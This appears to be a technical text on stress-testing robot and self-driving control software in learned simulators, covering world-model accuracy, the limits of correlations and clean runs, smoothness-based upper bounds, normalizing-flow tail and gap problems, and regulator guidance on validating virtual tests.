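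### Simulators learned from video

A *world model* is a simulator that learns from recordings instead of following hand-written physics. Given a camera image and a robot's next movements, it generates a video of the predicted result. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Choromanski, Devin and colleagues tested eight versions of a two-armed robot's control software in a world model based on Google's video generator Veo, and compared the results with more than 1,600 real trials.

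The world model ranked the versions correctly. It also correctly predicted that an unfamiliar object to handle would cause the most trouble, followed by a new background and then an extra toy on the table. However, the success rates it predicted were too low.

Other world models overestimate success. The one in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) gave slightly higher scores than the real robot achieved. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports that baseline models often show a completed task after the robot has failed to grasp the object. Its training method reduced the average error in the estimated success rate from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, measured against a conventional simulator. In a stress test, overestimating success is more dangerous than underestimating it, because failures then appear as clean runs.

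Many of these studies report their agreement with reality as a correlation. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.98 for six robot policies. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports −0.88 for hazardous lane changes and −0.84 for late braking across six versions of a driving system. The minus signs presumably mean that the two scales run in opposite directions. With only six versions, a correlation of 0.88 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.24 to 0.99.

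A correlation also does not measure the level of risk. If three systems fail 1%, 2% and 3% of the time in reality and 10%, 20% and 30% in simulation, the correlation is 1. *MANIGUARD* (2026) compares simulated and physical runs of a robot arm in 12 matched settings, with 30 of each per setting. The correlation for safe task completion was 0.88, but the simulation predicted only which policy was safer, not how unsafe it was.

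A correlation between averages also doesn't show that individual failures are real. A robot could fail in one scene out of ten in both simulation and reality, but in different scenes. Choromanski and colleagues checked individual failures more directly. They added hazards to images and ran the robot's software in the generated scenes. When told to grab a red block quickly, the robot touched a person's hand, and when told to close a laptop, it left a pair of scissors inside. The real robot did the same when the researchers rebuilt the scenes with props.

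This is encouraging, but they do not say how many predicted failures they tried to reproduce. The same world model sometimes makes objects appear from nowhere, and an adversary searching it for high losses might well find such errors first.

### Why a clean run is weak evidence

Small cars tested by Stocco and colleagues passed 86 tests in simulation and then failed 25 of them on the track. They measured how much a network's steering varied in simulation when they randomly switched off parts of it. This variation was a fairly good guide to which tests would fail on the track, as the 42 tests with the most variation included 21 of the 25 failures. A tester who can repeat only half the clean runs should probably start with the ones that have the most variation.

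Even in a perfect simulator, a clean run may only mean that the search missed the failures. The highest loss the search finds is a lower bound on the true maximum and can be well below it, as in the earlier example with two failure regions.

Plain random testing that finds no failures gives a statistical upper bound on the failure probability p. If 3,000 scenarios drawn independently from P produce no failure, the tester can be 95% confident that p is below about 0.1%. A search that finds no failure in 3,000 runs doesn't give this bound, because its scenarios depend on one another and do not follow P.

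If searches from 200 starting scenarios drawn from P all find no failures, the tester can still be 95% confident that fewer than 1.5% of scenarios drawn from P would lead this search to a failure. But the 200 searches could easily miss a failure that the search reaches from only one starting point in a thousand.

A clean run after a repair needs careful interpretation. In the toy problem with failures above 5 and below −5, suppose a search finds a failure above 5 and the engineers repair it. If the next search starts from the old failing scenario, it may well find nothing, even though the failures below −5, half of the original ones, remain.

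Testers can measure how good a search is by planting faults, such as a delay in braking at certain angles, in the system. If the search misses half of the planted faults, its clean runs deserve little trust. Even a good score only shows that the search finds faults like the planted ones.

### When a search can give an upper bound

A tester can prove that no higher loss exists nearby if γ is small and the loss is smooth. Recall that the adversary moves each ordinary scenario x to the v that maximises h(v) = ℓ(θ, v) − ‖v − x‖²/(2γ). When γ is below 1/ρ, where ρ is the largest upward curvature of the loss, h has a single peak. The slope at any point then limits how much higher the peak can be:

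max h ≤ h(v) + ‖∇h(v)‖²/(2μ), with μ = 1/γ − ρ.

This gives an upper bound even when the search is unfinished. For example, if the loss is 0.2x² and γ = 1, then ρ = 0.4 and μ = 0.6. For a scenario at 1 that has not moved yet, h is 0.2 and its slope is 0.4. The bound is 0.2 + 0.16/1.2 = 0.333, which in this simple case is exactly the maximum of h.

Averaging these bounds over a standard normal P also gives 0.333. As shown earlier, adding δ²/(2γ) extends the bound to every process within a Wasserstein distance δ of P. With δ = 0.5, the average loss is at most 0.458. The true worst case, a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5, has an average loss of 0.45, so the bound is only about 0.008 too high.

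However, this guarantee bounds the average loss, and it limits the failure rate much less tightly. Suppose the system fails when |x| is at least 3, where the loss is 1.8. If the average loss is at most 0.458 and no loss is negative, failures can make up at most 0.458/1.8, or 25%, of scenarios. In the worst case just mentioned, they make up 4.6%.

The bound also covers only small departures from P, a limit that Cheng and colleagues point out for methods restricted to small γ. The tester also needs to know ρ, but with a black-box simulator they can estimate the curvature only at the scenarios they run, and it may be larger elsewhere. Averaging over a sample instead of all of P adds sampling error. The calculation concerns only losses in the simulator, so it doesn't protect against false confidence.

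### Collisions are not smooth

Many realistic losses have no finite ρ. For example, the loss |x| has a sharp corner at 0, and a scenario that starts there can move left or right with equal gain, however small γ is. The gap between a car and the nearest road user has similar corners wherever the nearest road user changes.

Contact also causes jumps. If the loss is the speed at impact, it is zero for a car that passes 1 cm from a cyclist and perhaps 30 km/h for one that just touches them. In neural bridge sampling, Sinha and colleagues assume that points where the loss has no gradient have a total probability of zero. This is reasonable for random sampling, which almost never lands exactly on such a point, but it isn't enough for an upper bound, which has to hold on both sides of the jump.

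A tester can avoid this problem by using a smooth loss that is never lower than the real one, because any upper bound on the smooth loss also holds for the real loss. For |x|, one such loss is √(x² + 0.01), which is at most 0.1 too high. But its curvature at 0 is 10, so γ must be below 0.1. Since the slope never exceeds 1, no scenario then moves further than 0.1, so the guarantee is valid but covers only very small changes.

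### Scenarios that a flow cannot produce

A search can also find no failures because the generator cannot produce the dangerous scenarios. For example, many flows turn a normal distribution into scenarios with a Lipschitz continuous map, meaning one that stretches distances by at most some factor L. Such a map cannot produce heavy tails, the relatively frequent extreme values that occur in some data on disasters and financial losses. A continuous flow has this limit if its velocity changes by at most K per unit of distance, in which case L is at most e^K.

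Suppose the size of a power outage, in some unit, exceeds t with probability 1/t² for any t above 1. Half of all outages are smaller than 1.4, and one in 10,000 is larger than 100. If a flow with L = 10 places the median correctly, it needs a latent input of about 9.9 to generate an outage of 100. A standard normal distribution produces a value that large less than once in 10²² draws. The flow could therefore match most of the recorded outages well and still never generate an outage of 100.

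An adversary's map does little to fix this if it can move outages only a short distance. Enlarging the ambiguity set doesn't help either. The true distribution in this example has infinite variance, so its Wasserstein distance from the flow's distribution is infinite, and the set won't contain it for any choice of δ.

One remedy is to draw the latent input from a heavy-tailed distribution. A variable that follows Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom exceeds a large value t with probability of about 1/(2t²), so stretching it by a factor of 1.4 gives the correct tail. However, the tester has to choose this distribution from data with few extreme events, a difficulty Deo's method also faces. Training the flow on the logarithm of the outage size also helps, but with a normal latent input and a Lipschitz map, the tail still eventually becomes too light.

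Continuous maps also have trouble with separate groups of scenarios. Suppose real cyclists pass a parked van on the left or right in equal numbers, and none rides between −2 m and 2 m, where the van stands. A continuous map that produces both groups from a single normal variable must also produce every position in between. If L is 10, this 4 m gap corresponds to a latent interval around zero that is at least 0.4 wide and contains about 16% of the probability, so about one generated cyclist in six rides into the van. With L = 100, it is still about one in 60. Maps with more variables can reduce the share of scenarios generated between the groups but cannot bring it to zero.

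A constraint check can filter out the impossible cyclists. A more serious risk is that when a flow learns to generate two separate kinds of failure, training can remove the bridge between them by dropping one kind altogether. The flow's later clean runs then provide no evidence about the missing kind.

Using several separate starting distributions, as in Helal and Elvira's FAMIS, avoids the bridge. A designer can also train several flows and choose one at random for each scenario. The tester then needs to save that choice along with z to replay a failure.

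### High density does not mean plausible

Once a search has found a failure, the tester has to decide whether it is plausible. A flow can calculate the density of any scenario, but with many variables, trusting only high-density failures can lead to serious mistakes.

Suppose a scenario consists of 100 independent sensor errors, each with a standard normal distribution. The scenario with the highest density has zero error in every reading. Its density is about e⁵⁰ times that of a typical scenario, but no real sensor gives 100 perfect readings in a row. Typical scenarios occur despite their lower density because there are so many more of them.

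Data from a different process can therefore have a higher density than the flow's training data. If a sensor's errors are half their normal size, the resulting scenarios typically have e³⁷·⁵ times the density of normal ones under P, although P would practically never generate them. Similarly, flows trained on photographs can give simple images of an unfamiliar kind a higher density than the training photographs.

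The length of the latent input z is a better guide. If z has 100 numbers, its squared length lies between about 74 and 130 in 95% of draws, so very small and very large values are both suspicious. But this test can also pass implausible scenarios. One error of 10 and 99 errors of zero give a squared length of exactly 100, even though a single error that large would occur only about once in 10²³ readings. An adversary constrained only by squared length could therefore concentrate all the error in one reading.

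Testers should therefore also check individual variables and their combinations, and look for similar events in real recordings. A strict density threshold may also remove real failures, making a search that found them look like a clean run.

### What regulators ask of simulated tests

According to the survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues, the UN's NATM guidelines for assessing automated driving recommend that testers compare virtual tests with physical ones and justify any conclusion that goes beyond the scenarios they compared.

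The second recommendation is hard to meet with a transport map, because the map moves scenarios away from ordinary conditions, and so usually away from the scenarios that testers used to check the simulator. A manufacturer could rebuild a few generated failures on a track, as Fremont and colleagues did, and choose ones that cover the directions in which the map moves scenarios. The track tests would then give some support to conclusions about the generated scenarios that lie between the rebuilt ones.

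Euro NCAP also accepts virtual tests for its ratings. Its protocol first checks the simulation model and then verifies results with physical tests. The simulation may assume that the car's perception is perfect. Lambertenghi and colleagues stress that such a result supports a limited assessment and does not establish that perception is robust. In the small-car experiments with the depth-sensor program, assuming perfect perception removed every failure.

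How closely a simulator has to match reality is much less settled. Lambertenghi and colleagues want researchers to establish measurable limits by experiment for each kind of claim. They recommend pairing each simulated test with a matching physical one and counting false alarms and false confidence separately. They suggest that the verdict may have to remain open when a plausible simulator error could change the result. A car that stops 10 cm from a cyclist in a simulator with an error of 30 cm would then neither pass nor fail until someone tests it physically.

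They also warn assessors against treating tests as independent evidence when the tests share modelling errors. If the simulator makes cyclists too easy to detect, ten thousand clean runs all contain that error. Updates to the driving software or the simulator can also make earlier comparisons out of date. Lambertenghi and colleagues propose methods to identify which comparisons an update affects, so that manufacturers would not have to repeat every physical test each time.
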